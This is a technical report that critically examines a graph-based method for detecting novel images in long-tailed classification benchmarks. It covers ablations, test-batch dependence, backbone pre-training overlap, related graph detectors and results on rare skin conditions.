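At test time, Udayangani and colleagues build a new graph from the test images, both known and novel, and run the trained GCN on it. They can do this because W applies to features rather than to particular images. The new graph doesn't include the 50 training trucks, but a test truck can link to other test trucks, and the CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 of them.

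### When averaging with neighbours helps

This report uses its own model, which reduces the problem to two groups, known trucks and novel images, and a single feature. Each image's feature value is its group's mean plus independent random noise. If the standard deviation of the noise equals the gap between the two means, the feature alone gives an AUROC of 76.0%.

Averaging a truck with seven other trucks leaves the mean unchanged and divides the noise by √8, or 2.83. If the same happens to the novel images, AUROC rises to 97.7%. Neighbours from the wrong group spoil this by pulling the means together. If they supply a share q of the eight averaged values on both sides, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2q of its original size. The ratio of gap to noise therefore changes by a factor of

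$$(1-2q)\sqrt{8}$$

which is greater than 1 only if q is below about 0.32. Two wrong neighbours out of seven make q equal to 0.25, so averaging still helps. Three make it 0.375, and averaging does harm. The table shows the AUROC after one, two and three rounds:

| Wrong neighbours out of 7 | Gap remaining after one round | AUROC, one round | AUROC, two rounds | AUROC, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
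| 0 | 100% | 97.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 93.3 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 84.1 | 83.6 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 69.1 | 59.7 | 54.2 |

Further rounds help if one neighbour is wrong but gradually undo the gain if two are wrong. The figures for two and three rounds are best cases because they assume that the neighbours of an image's neighbours are all different images.

The model also assumes equal weights, equal noise in both groups and the same number of wrong neighbours for every image, and it leaves out the learned weights. Its least realistic assumption is that noise is independent, because the method picks neighbours for their similarity. A photo of a truck on grass tends to link to other photos with grass, and averaging them doesn't remove the grass. If the noise in any two of the eight images has a correlation of 0.3, averaging divides the noise by only 1.6. Then q must be below 0.19,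 which allows one wrong neighbour.

Noise also affects which neighbours an image gets. A truck whose features resemble those of novel images will link to novel images, so q tends to be highest for the trucks that most need help. The graph therefore depends heavily on the starting features. When Udayangani and colleagues built it on a backbone trained from scratch, detection on CIFAR10-LT got worse.

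Whether a neighbour is wrong depends on the task. An automobile is a harmless neighbour for a truck in novelty detection because both classes are known, but it can make the truck harder to classify. In the CIFAR100-LT training graph, Udayangani and colleagues found that most neighbours of tail-class images also came from tail classes. But they report that most outliers ended up among tail-class images, where wrong links harm detection most.

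More general theory supports both parts of the model. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, studied two groups of points in a random graph. They show that one graph convolution lets a straight boundary separate groups whose means are roughly √D times closer together, where D is the expected number of links per point.

In *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues derived how wrong links affect the gap between groups. If a is the probability of a link within a group and b the probability of a link between groups, each layer multiplies the gap by (a − b)/(a + b). The share of links that cross between groups, q, is b/(a + b), so this is the factor 1 − 2q again.

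The rule is less reliable for predicting gains. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), an audit of anomaly detection on graph data, tested a similar rule on 16 classes. That rule predicts a gain whenever h√d exceeds 1, where d is the number of links and h reflects how strongly a class's members connect to each other. Real graphs have so many links that the rule almost always predicted a gain. But results got worse for classes that were already easy to separate by their features, regardless of h.

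### Results on the three benchmarks

The paper's fairest baseline for the graph method is the softmax score of the same pre-trained backbone, fine-tuned on the long-tailed data without a graph. This baseline had the second-highest AUROC on all three benchmarks.

| | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, graph | 97.43 | 85.09 | 74.76 |
| AUROC, softmax | 94.10 | 79.04 | 72.27 |
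| FPR95, graph | 10.60 | 50.34 | 82.42 |
| FPR95, softmax | 23.15 | 58.85 | 85.09 |
| Tail accuracy, graph | 88.76 | 51.17 | 38.31 |
| Tail accuracy, softmax | 78.12 | 38.22 | 29.56 |
| Head accuracy, graph | 90.71 | 74.76 | 64.84 |
| Head accuracy, softmax | 93.20 | 73.82 | 68.02 |

Tail classes benefit most from the graph method. On CIFAR10-LT, it classifies them almost as accurately as head classes, while the softmax baseline has a 15-point gap between the two. On ImageNet-LT, the graph method gains 8.75 points in tail accuracy, but it finishes only one point above balanced energy, which reached 37.32% without pre-training.

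The graph method's AUROC also drops little when the training data are long-tailed. After balanced training, it was 97.84 on CIFAR-10 and 87.17 on CIFAR-100. Long-tailed training lowered these scores by 0.4 and 2.1 points, far less than it lowered OE's. The balanced test graph may explain some of this robustness, because it gives rare classes as many potential neighbours as common ones.

Performance still varies widely with the novel images. On CIFAR100-LT, AUROC was 97.02 for house numbers but 75.08 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a hard test, and OE, PASCL and EAT scored about 13 points lower on it.

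The paper's tables show a few exceptions to the graph method's lead. On CIFAR100-LT, balanced energy has a lower FPR95 than the graph on LSUN (52.04 against 59.57) and Places365 (57.52 against 58.87). However, balanced energy's FPR95 counts OOD as positive, while the graph's, according to the paper, counts ID as positive. Counting ID as positive raises balanced energy's average by about 14 points, so both exceptions could disappear under a single definition. Balanced energy also has a slightly higher AUROC on LSUN (83.83 against 83.29), which the difference in definitions doesn't affect.

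The exception is ImageNet-LT, where the neighbour score's FPR95 was about four points lower than the graph's. This comparison is more reliable because the same team computed both figures. The graph's AUROC of 74.76 also isn't the highest published for this benchmark. In Feng and colleagues' reruns, two older detectors with outlier classes scored higher without a pre-trained backbone.

### Over-smoothing

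Over-smoothing means that averaging has made images from different classes too similar to tell apart. Wu and colleagues explain it as a competition between denoising, which makes images of the same class more alike, and mixing, which makes images of different classes more alike. Mixing continues at the same rate with every layer, but denoising depends on reaching new images and fades once the network has reached them all. This can happen after a few layers, and many GCNs have no more than four.

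Some averaging is still better than none. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) proves for simplified networks that averaging can draw members of the same group together faster than it merges the groups. Averaging can also shrink noisy directions in feature space faster than informative ones.

More neighbours can cause over-smoothing in the same way as more layers. Udayangani and colleagues varied k on CIFAR10-LT and found that as k grew, head accuracy fell while tail and overall accuracy rose. They attribute the fall to head-class images receiving too much information from their neighbours. The averaging model fits this result if head-class features start with little noise, because those images then gain little from denoising but still suffer from mixing. The published plot covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show which k is best for detection.

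A wrong neighbour does more harm when k is small. With two neighbours, averaging divides independent noise by √3, or 1.73, but a single wrong neighbour cuts the gap to a third. The ratio of gap to noise then falls to 58% of its value before averaging. So the setting for ImageNet-LT works only if both neighbours are usually right, which is more likely for the two closest images than for the seven closest.

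The loss of accuracy is easier to see on balanced data, where there are no rare classes to offset it. On CIFAR-100, the graph method classified 70.37% of known images correctly, compared with 79.82% for the fine-tuned backbone without a graph. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 91.40% and 95.91%. The nine-point difference on CIFAR-100 is not small, although Udayangani and colleagues describe the effect of a higher k on accuracy that way. Some of the difference may come from the backbone, which the baseline fine-tunes and the graph method mostly keeps fixed.

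### Computing time

The graph method takes about 2.1 milliseconds per image at inference on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for most other methods. OE and COCL are the fastest at 0.11, about 19 times faster than it is. Raising k from 3 to 10 adds only 0.02 milliseconds, so nearly all the extra time goes into finding neighbours and building the graph.

These times come from a test with 20,000 images, half known and half novel. At 2.1 milliseconds per image, the full set takes 42 seconds. An exact search compares every image with every other, so a test set twice as large needs four times as many comparisons. Udayangani and colleagues suggest sampling only part of each neighbourhood to reduce computation.

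Training the GCN took 533 seconds with k = 7, compared with 690 for OE and 3,527 for EAT, because it has about 579,000 parameters while most competing methods train 11.6 million. The 533 seconds include refitting the batch normalisation layers and building the graph, but not the original training of the backbone.

### Other graph-based detectors for images

Most research on "graph OOD detection" concerns data that are already graphs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of flagging molecules that differ from a reference set. Only a few detectors build a graph from separate images, and they use it in different ways.

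Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, link a test image to stored training images and add up the similarities, without a GCN or extra training. The OOD score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}, \qquad k(x,x_i) = \max(0,\cos(f,f_i))\; p\cdot p_i$$

where f and f_i are the features of the two images and p and p_i their class probabilities. The product p·p_i is the probability that both belong to the same class if the predictions are right. On ImageNet, this beat nine other scores, including the neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues, and it still did so with only 0.4% of the training images. It added just 0.1 milliseconds per image.

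ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size. If they weren't, the sum would favour images that resemble the larger classes. In CIFAR10-LT, even a perfectly recognised truck could reach a total similarity of only about 50, because each of the roughly 50 stored trucks adds at most 1. Suppose a novel image has a 10% probability of being an airplane and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to each of the 5,000 stored airplanes. If the network is certain about those airplanes, they alone contribute 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 150, so the novel image looks more familiar than the truck. Averaging the similarities within each class would remove the larger classes' advantage.

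AHGC, the method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024), uses a graph only during training, and the finished network scores each test image separately. The method links labelled CIFAR images with unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet, then cuts weak links to split the graph into clusters. If enough images in a cluster share a label, the method gives that label to the cluster's unlabelled images. A tabby cat from Tiny ImageNet can thus become a training example for CIFAR-10's cat class. This could help rare classes, but Fang and colleagues tested it only on balanced data.

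At least one figure in the paper's most striking result must be wrong. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and Tiny ImageNet as the novel data, the paper reports an FPR95 of 0.49%, 81.24 points better than the next method, and an AUROC of 89.19. An FPR95 that low implies an AUROC of at least 94.5, whichever group counts as positive.

A later paper, *Exploiting Vision Language Model for Training-Free 3D Point Cloud OOD Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), spreads scores rather than features through a graph. It uses a model that places 3D scans of objects and text in the same feature space. The graph links text descriptions of the known classes to test scans, and test scans to each other. The descriptions start with a score of 1 and the scans with 0. Over five rounds, each scan takes on a weighted mixture of its neighbours' scores, and scans with high final scores are classed as known.

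The method then sets the scores of the most confidently known scans to 1 and those of the least familiar to −1, and repeats the process. On ScanObjectNN, a set of real scanned objects, AUROC was 73.2 with plain similarity to the descriptions, 76.4 with basic score spreading, and 78.6 with all additions. The graph took about 2% of the running time. Like the GCN method, the method depends on the other test inputs. It also labels a fixed share of them as novel, 5% by default, so it would make mistakes if fewer were novel.

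Some graph-based detectors don't compare test images with each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a graph that links patches of a single image to text prompts, so it contains no information about other images.

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021) addresses a different task, detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Its method builds a separate graph for each input, linking the input to stored reference images, and uses graph attention to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. This method could classify a single photograph without a batch of others, and attention might reduce the influence of wrong neighbours. No published study seems to have tried it on long-tailed novelty detection, where there would again be few stored images of rare classes.

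## What the graph itself contributes, and how it depends on the test batch

The graph method of Udayangani and colleagues combines a pre-trained backbone, refitted normalisation layers, a three-layer network and links between similar images. Only the links carry information between samples. Most of the methods it beats were trained from scratch on the long-tailed data, so the main results can't show how much the links add. Ablations are needed to measure that.

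Pre-training helps a lot even without a graph. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a network on small ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR. On balanced CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 69.4 to 83.1. On an uneven CIFAR-10 with classes of 250 to 5,000 images, it cut the error rate for the smaller classes from 26.0% to 8.8%.

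### The same features with and without links

Udayangani and colleagues attached three heads to the same refitted backbone. A head turns the network's features into class probabilities. The first was a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the features. The second was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers that processes each image separately. It had as many layers and trainable weights as the GCN, which was the third head.

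The MLP is a nearly ideal control for the GCN. If every image were linked only to itself, the GCN's update rule would become $\phi(HW)$, an ordinary MLP layer. A consistent difference between the two heads should therefore come from the links between images.

| | CIFAR10-LT, linear | CIFAR10-LT, MLP | CIFAR10-LT, GCN | CIFAR100-LT, linear | CIFAR100-LT, MLP | CIFAR100-LT, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
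| AUROC | 92.59 | 96.73 | 97.43 | 78.01 | 83.83 | 85.09 |
| FPR95 | 34.06 | 15.90 | 10.60 | 64.11 | 53.88 | 50.34 |
| Accuracy | 80.23 | 87.63 | 89.74 | 55.66 | 61.62 | 62.97 |
| Head accuracy | 94.18 | 94.64 | 90.71 | 77.94 | 79.12 | 74.76 |
| Tail accuracy | 66.28 | 80.61 | 88.76 | 33.38 | 44.13 | 51.17 |

Replacing the linear head with the GCN raises AUROC by 4.84 points on CIFAR10-LT and 7.08 on CIFAR100-LT. An MLP, which doesn't compare images, achieves 4.14 and 5.82 of those points. The links between images add the remaining 0.70 and 1.26 points, or 14% and 18% of the gain. The graph can seem responsible for the whole gain because the paper's main ablation compares only the linear head with the GCN, and the MLP results are in the supplement.

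The links account for a larger share of the improvement in the other measures. For FPR95, the share is 23% on CIFAR10-LT and 26% on CIFAR100-LT. For tail accuracy, it is 36% and 40%, respectively.

These gains are small but probably real. Udayangani and colleagues report averages over six runs but not the spread. If the two heads vary as much from run to run as OE did in Wang and colleagues' tests, both AUROC gains exceed three standard errors.

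The MLP would also have beaten every competing method in the paper's main results. The strongest of these was the softmax score of the same backbone, fine-tuned on the long-tailed data, with AUROCs of 94.10 on CIFAR10-LT and 79.04 on CIFAR100-LT. On each dataset, the MLP alone accounts for 79% of the graph method's AUROC lead over that baseline and 58% of its FPR95 lead. The links account for more than half of the lead in tail accuracy (8.15 of 10.64 points on CIFAR10-LT and 7.04 of 12.95 on CIFAR100-LT).

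Compared with the MLP, the links raise tail accuracy but lower head accuracy by 3.93 points on CIFAR10-LT and 4.36 on CIFAR100-LT, so overall accuracy rises by only 2.11 and 1.35 points. Correcting the outputs for class frequency also tends to favour rare classes over common ones, and it needs no neighbours. In Miao and colleagues' tests, such a correction raised tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT by 20 points. The published ablations don't test the MLP with the same correction, so it is unclear how much of the graph's advantage on rare classes would remain.

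No MLP results exist for ImageNet-LT, where the graph method's AUROC was 2.49 points higher than the fine-tuned backbone's. If the links contributed the same share of that lead as on the CIFAR sets, they would account for about half a point of it.

### Which novel images the links help with

On CIFAR10-LT, the links improve AUROC and FPR95 for all six sets of novel images. FPR95 falls most on Places365, from 14.86% to 5.89%, and Tiny ImageNet, from 28.66% to 19.93%.

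The gains on CIFAR100-LT are less even across test sets. FPR95 falls by 8.70 points on the house numbers in SVHN and by 8.65 on the scenes in LSUN, and these two sets account for about four-fifths of the average gain. On the other four sets, it falls by between 0.17 and 1.98 points. On Textures, the MLP has a slightly higher AUROC (90.95 against 90.88).

Images of house numbers look alike, so they probably link mostly to one another, and averaging then makes them easier to recognise as a group. This doesn't explain why the links help so much with LSUN scenes and so little with Places365 scenes.

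Udayangani and colleagues also plot the two heads' features in two dimensions, with CIFAR-10 classes as known and CIFAR-100 images as novel. The groups are much more clearly separated in the GCN's plot, but its AUROC on this pair of datasets is only slightly higher, at 92.08 compared with 91.11 for the MLP. Averaging pulls linked images together even when the links are wrong, so tight clusters are expected and are little evidence of better detection.

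Another figure in the paper shows that the graph method spreads its classification errors more evenly over the classes of CIFAR100-LT than a linear head on a backbone without refitted layers. The improvement therefore combines the effects of refitting, extra layers and links.

### How much depends on the backbone

The graph can reduce performance when the backbone is poor. Udayangani and colleagues built it on features from a network trained from scratch with OE. On CIFAR10-LT, adding the graph lowered AUROC from 89.77 to 84.25, and AUROC fell on every set of novel images. Accuracy also dropped, from 62.80% to 56.62% on tail classes and from 84.92% to 76.84% on head classes. On CIFAR100-LT, AUROC rose slightly, from 72.91 to 73.93.

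According to the paper, the graph "barely brings an improvement" over a linear classifier. That fits CIFAR100-LT, but on CIFAR10-LT the graph lowers performance by 5.5 points. Some of this drop may reflect differences in training, because the figures without a graph match those of Wang and colleagues and were probably copied from them. For the same reason, the FPR95 values in these rows may use different definitions.

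A likely explanation is that a network trained from scratch places trucks close to novel images, so many of a truck's neighbours are novel. *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, describes a similar failure in data that already form a graph. Passing OOD scores along the links may fail when most links join known items to novel ones.

Pre-trained features aren't enough on their own either. On CIFAR100-LT, a linear head on the unadjusted pre-trained backbone reached an AUROC of 72.17, slightly below OE trained from scratch. Refitting the normalisation layers raised this to 78.01. With the GCN as the head, refitting raised AUROC from 81.40 to 85.09, a gain almost three times as large as the one from adding links to the MLP.

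### Results with smaller test batches

All of the graph results so far come from a single graph containing every known and novel test image. A deployed system would receive its inputs a few at a time, so Udayangani and colleagues divided the test images into random batches and built a separate graph for each. The last row of the table gives the MLP's scores, which don't depend on the batch.

| Inputs per graph | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR10-LT, accuracy | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR100-LT, FPR95 | CIFAR100-LT, accuracy | CIFAR100-LT, tail accuracy |
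|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 95.96 | 83.19 | 69.15 | 77.66 | 32.90 | 17.68 |
| 1,024 | 96.57 | 86.35 | 75.22 | 69.90 | 42.17 | 26.59 |
| 2,048 | 96.86 | 87.58 | 79.81 | 62.14 | 50.45 | 35.56 |
| 4,096 | 97.11 | 88.63 | 82.51 | 56.43 | 56.09 | 42.46 |
| 8,192 | 97.25 | 89.15 | 83.84 | 53.30 | 59.42 | 46.90 |
| All | 97.43 | 89.74 | 85.09 | 50.34 | 62.97 | 51.17 |
| *MLP, no graph* | 96.73 | 87.63 | 83.83 | 53.88 | 61.62 | 44.13 |

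Udayangani and colleagues write that the method "exhibits stability in batch inference" and performs almost as well in batches as with all samples, especially when the batches are larger. This is fair for detection on CIFAR10-LT, where AUROC falls by only 1.5 points between the full test set and batches of 512, but not for CIFAR100-LT, where AUROC falls by 16 points and accuracy by 30.

With test batches of 512 on CIFAR100-LT, the graph method does worse than OE trained from scratch, which has an AUROC of 72.91 and an accuracy of 39.51%. With batches of 1,024, its AUROC is still below that of the linear head on the same features. It matches the MLP's AUROC only with batches of 8,192, where its accuracy is still 2.2 points lower. It beats the MLP on both measures only with the full test graph.

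On CIFAR10-LT, the graph has a lower FPR95 than the MLP in batches of 1,024 inputs (14.13% against 15.90%), a higher AUROC from 2,048 inputs, and higher accuracy from 4,096. A user with ten classes and thousands of inputs to process together would therefore benefit somewhat from the links. With 100 classes or smaller batches, the MLP is usually the better choice, and it avoids the neighbour search that takes up most of the graph method's running time.

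The same image can also have different neighbours in different batches, so it could be accepted in one and rejected in another. The published figures are averages and don't show how often this happens.

### Counting the available neighbours

The graph links each image to its seven most similar neighbours, but a small batch may not contain seven others of the same class. Suppose 256 of the 512 images in a batch are spread over the 100 known classes of CIFAR-100, and the rest are novel. An average known image then has only about 2.5 others of its class to link to, so at least four of its seven neighbours must come from other classes or from the novel images.

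The same calculation for other batch sizes shows how quickly the shortage eases. The last column is the share of known images with at least seven others of their class in the batch, treating the number of such images as a Poisson variable:

| Inputs per graph | Others of the same class, CIFAR-10 | Others of the same class, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 images with at least seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
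| 1,024 | 51 | 5.1 | 25% |
| 2,048 | 102 | 10 | 88% |
| 4,096 | 205 | 20 | over 99% |

The share of known images ranges from about 22% to 64% across the test sets. At the lower end, a batch of 512 would contain only about one image per CIFAR-100 class.

If this shortage explains the losses, batches with similar numbers of images per class should lose similar amounts, and they do. Each image has 25 others of its class in a batch of 512 from CIFAR-10, and 20 in a batch of 4,096 from CIFAR-100. Compared with the full test graph, accuracy falls by 6.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for CIFAR-100, and AUROC falls by 1.5 and 2.6 points.

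AUROC keeps improving beyond 2,048 inputs, even though most images already have enough potential neighbours of their own class at that size. When the features are imperfect, an image's seven most similar images are more likely to include some from its own class if the batch contains more of them.

Detection may suffer along with classification because neighbours from other known classes can make an image's features a mixture of several classes. No class then gets a high probability, and since the OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, the image looks novel.

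Using a smaller k in small batches would reduce the number of wrong neighbours, but each remaining one would have more weight. A system could also add stored training images to every test graph, so that even a single input would have neighbours. That would bring the long-tail problem into the test graph, because the rarest classes of CIFAR100-LT have only five training images each. Udayangani and colleagues report neither variant.

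Other methods that rely on the test batch have a similar problem. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) points out that small batches are uneven by chance even when the whole test set is balanced. In that paper, a network that recomputed its normalisation statistics from each batch of corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 85.2% accurate with 200 images per batch. With four images per batch, it was 71.5% accurate, slightly worse than without adaptation.

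### Uneven test streams

The test sets are balanced, so rare classes have as many potential neighbours in the test graph as common ones. This advantage disappears if rare classes stay rare after deployment.

If the known half of each batch had the same class shares as CIFAR10-LT, a truck in a batch of 512 would have on average one other truck to link to, compared with 25 in a balanced batch. An average of seven would require a batch of about 3,500 inputs, or about 30,000 for the rarest classes of CIFAR100-LT. The links improve tail accuracy most, so an uneven stream would reduce their benefit where it is largest. The average AUROC might not reflect this, because most of the known images would come from common classes.

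No published test of the GCN seems to use a long-tailed test stream, but Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) tested related classifiers in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*. These classifiers label a batch of 75 images jointly, using a few labelled examples of each of five classes. The paper compared batches with equal class sizes to batches with random class sizes.

LaplacianShot, which encourages images with similar features to have similar predictions, lost 4.7 points of accuracy in uneven batches with one labelled example per class, but gained 0.5 points with 20. PT-MAP, which forces its predictions to cover all classes equally, lost 17 to 18 points however many labelled examples it had. The GCN doesn't force its predictions to be balanced, so an uneven batch would probably hurt it mainly through the shortage of neighbours.

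A graph method can also fail when neighbours are plentiful. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested ZLaP, which builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, by spreading class labels through a similarity graph. Averaged over eleven datasets, ZLaP raised CLIP's accuracy from 65.2% to 66.4% when the graph covered a full dataset with all its classes. In batches of 1,000 images from only 5 to 25 classes, ZLaP's accuracy fell to 41.5%.

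Those batches had at least 40 images per class on average, so a lack of neighbours can't be the reason. Zanella and colleagues attribute the result to assumptions about how many classes a batch contains. It is uncertain whether this applies to the GCN, which keeps its trained weights fixed. A batch with few classes would give each image more neighbours of its own class and might even help.

### A novel input on its own

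Novel images are common in the CIFAR tests, and each test takes them from a single collection. An image of a house number is therefore tested alongside thousands of other house numbers, and the graph can average it with those. In most applications, novel inputs would be rarer and more varied.

If a batch of CIFAR-10 images contains a single photograph of a fox, all seven of its neighbours must be known images. If the graph gives equal weight to the fox and its neighbours, the fox's own features make up one-eighth of the average after one layer. After three layers they make up about 4%, assuming that the neighbours have no other neighbours in common. If the seven neighbours all show dogs, the fox's averaged features resemble a dog's and the detector accepts the image. If they show several different classes, the network's confidence may be low enough for the detector to reject it.

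The averaging model used earlier to study wrong neighbours illustrates the size of this effect. In that model, one round of averaging raised AUROC from 76% to 97.7% when novel images had only novel neighbours. If all images have only known neighbours, the gap between known and novel images shrinks to an eighth of its original size and AUROC falls to 60%.

Nobody seems to have tested the GCN with isolated novel inputs. The closest experiments are on methods that update a classifier during testing. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) varies the share of novel images in a batch from 25% to 75%. Existing methods were highly sensitive to batches that mixed known and novel inputs, but worked well when the two came in separate batches. Even 25% is far more than a clinic would expect.

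*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector can depend less on the current batch. Its method, DART, keeps one running average of features for known inputs and another for novel ones, and scores each image by its relative distance from the two. DART and AdaptOD both carry information over from earlier inputs, whereas the GCN starts again with every graph.

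DART still needs an initial batch, because it uses softmax confidence to divide the first inputs into a known group and a novel group. It would make this division even if every input were known. In the main experiments, half of each batch is novel, so those experiments don't show how well DART works when novel inputs are rare.

### What the backbone had already seen

The backbone for the CIFAR benchmarks was pre-trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many types of cats, dogs and trucks. To check whether this overlap with CIFAR-10 helped, Udayangani and colleagues removed 153 related classes and repeated the pre-training. They took the list of classes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had run a similar check on pre-training.

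| CIFAR10-LT | All 1,000 classes | 153 classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.43 | 96.55 |
| FPR95 | 10.60 | 14.66 |
| Accuracy | 89.74 | 87.78 |
| Tail accuracy | 88.76 | 86.60 |

The method still beats its rivals after the removal, so its success doesn't depend on having seen these classes. But removing them lowers AUROC by 0.88 points, slightly more than the 0.70 points that the links add over the MLP. Part of that drop may come from pre-training on about 15% fewer classes. There is no matching test for CIFAR100-LT, which has ten times as many classes that could overlap with ImageNet.

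The check also does not cover the overlap between the pre-training data and one of the novel test sets. Tiny ImageNet, one of the six novel sets, consists of 200 ImageNet classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used it as the known data, they removed all 200 classes from pre-training. Udayangani and colleagues use it as novel data and describe no such step. Their backbone has therefore learned to recognise many of the classes that the detector is supposed to flag as novel.

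Whether this makes detection easier depends on how the backbone was pre-trained. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10, and tested them on novel images from ImageNet classes and on less familiar ones, such as shrunken scenes from LSUN. With a backbone pre-trained with labels, AUROC was 98.16 on the ImageNet images and 93.07 on the scenes. With DINO, which learns without labels, AUROC was 80.00 on the ImageNet images and 86.89 on the scenes.

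Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels teaches a network to group images of the same class tightly, so familiar novel classes form compact clusters away from the known ones. Without labels, these novel classes are more scattered and can fall among the known classes.

The graph method's CIFAR backbone was trained with labels, so the overlap probably makes Tiny ImageNet easier for the method. The effect on the average is likely modest, since on CIFAR100-LT the method beats OE by 12.0 points on Tiny ImageNet and by an average of 12.2 points over all six sets.

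For ImageNet-LT, DINO's pre-training data overlaps with the known classes rather than the novel ones. This could make rare known classes easier to recognise without making the novel ones familiar.

Neither overlap should affect the comparison between the MLP and the GCN much, since both use the same backbone. The overlaps matter when comparing the graph method with PASCL, COCL and other methods whose models were trained from scratch.

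### Stronger backbones and balanced data

Udayangani and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. They used a large version, ViT-L/16, pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the whole network before extracting features.

| | CIFAR10-LT, no graph | CIFAR10-LT, graph | CIFAR100-LT, no graph | CIFAR100-LT, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
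| AUROC | 97.81 | 98.34 | 86.81 | 89.26 |
| FPR95 | 7.66 | 4.36 | 37.51 | 28.31 |
| Accuracy | 94.97 | 95.80 | 69.74 | 74.90 |
| Head accuracy | 97.30 | 96.18 | 88.62 | 86.20 |
| Tail accuracy | 92.64 | 95.42 | 50.86 | 63.61 |

The transformer without a graph has a higher AUROC than the smaller ResNet18 with one, by 0.38 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.72 points on CIFAR100-LT. Changing the backbone therefore improves AUROC more than adding a graph to ResNet18, and without a graph the detector can score each image separately.

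Adding the graph to the transformer improves detection further and raises tail accuracy on CIFAR100-LT by almost 13 points. But there is no MLP result for the transformer, so some of this gain may come from the GCN's extra layers. Those layers probably matter less here than with ResNet18, because the whole transformer had already adapted to the long-tailed data. The graph again lowers head accuracy, by 1.1 and 2.4 points.

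Results on balanced data could show whether the links help rare classes in particular or detection in general. The most useful comparison available is with Choi and colleagues' balanced energy, which used no pre-training. The graph method's lead in AUROC is:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| Long-tailed | 4.87 | 7.34 |

The lead is several times larger with long-tailed data, so the method as a whole helps most when some classes are rare. Pre-training could account for much of the difference, since it supplies general visual features that a network can't learn from 50 images of trucks. The MLP alone outperforms balanced energy by 4.17 and 6.08 points on the long-tailed sets.

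The classification results show the effect of the links more clearly than the detection results do. Compared with the MLP, the links raise tail accuracy and lower head accuracy on both long-tailed datasets, so they help classification only on rare classes. For detection, the paper doesn't report AUROC separately for head and tail classes, or any MLP results after balanced training. Either would help show whether the extra 0.70 and 1.26 points come from rare classes.

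## Evidence from medical images and vision-language models

Researchers created the long tails in the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks by removing images. In medicine, some classes are rare because few patients have the condition, and a new disease can look much like a known one. Experiments on medical images support the earlier findings that adding an outlier class works better than OE and that distance scores do poorly on imbalanced data. But methods that do well on CIFAR barely detect new diseases in these experiments.

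### Rare skin conditions as novel inputs

Roy and colleagues treated rare skin conditions as novel and trained their detector on 8,854 cases of the 26 common ones. They used 68 of the rare conditions as training outliers, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing. None of the test conditions appeared in training, but the training outliers came from the same clinics and also showed skin disease, whereas CIFAR detectors use assorted web images as outliers.

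The hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss gives each of the 68 outlier conditions in the training data its own class. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the network to separate known cases from outliers using the total probability of these 68 classes. This total is also the OOD score.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis score, no outliers | 68.1 | 69.1 |
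| OE | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One outlier class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| One outlier class per condition | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| Full HOD loss | 79.4 | 74.0 |

Using one outlier class beats OE by 2.7 points, and splitting that class by condition adds another 2.7. EAT's published tests don't include the second comparison, although its outlier classes aren't real diagnoses. AUROC also rose with more outlier conditions in training, from 73.1 with 17 to 77.4 with 34 and 79.4 with all 68. The number of cases grew too, so variety may not be the only reason.

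The Mahalanobis score came last. Roy and colleagues attribute this to having too few cases of some known conditions to estimate how 512 features vary.

Comparing samples did help in one experiment. Roy and colleagues pre-trained networks on unlabelled skin photographs in two ways. SimCLR pulls together the features of two altered copies of one photograph, while MICLe pulls together those of different photographs of the same case. With the HOD loss, AUROC was 77.0 after ordinary ImageNet pre-training, 77.2 with SimCLR and 78.8 with MICLe. With a single outlier class, the figures were 74.7, 75.2 and 76.7. Pairing different photographs added about 1.5 points over pairing copies. Photographs of one case show the same condition, so they provide same-class pairs without labels.

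None of this shows how a detector would treat a rare condition that it is supposed to know.

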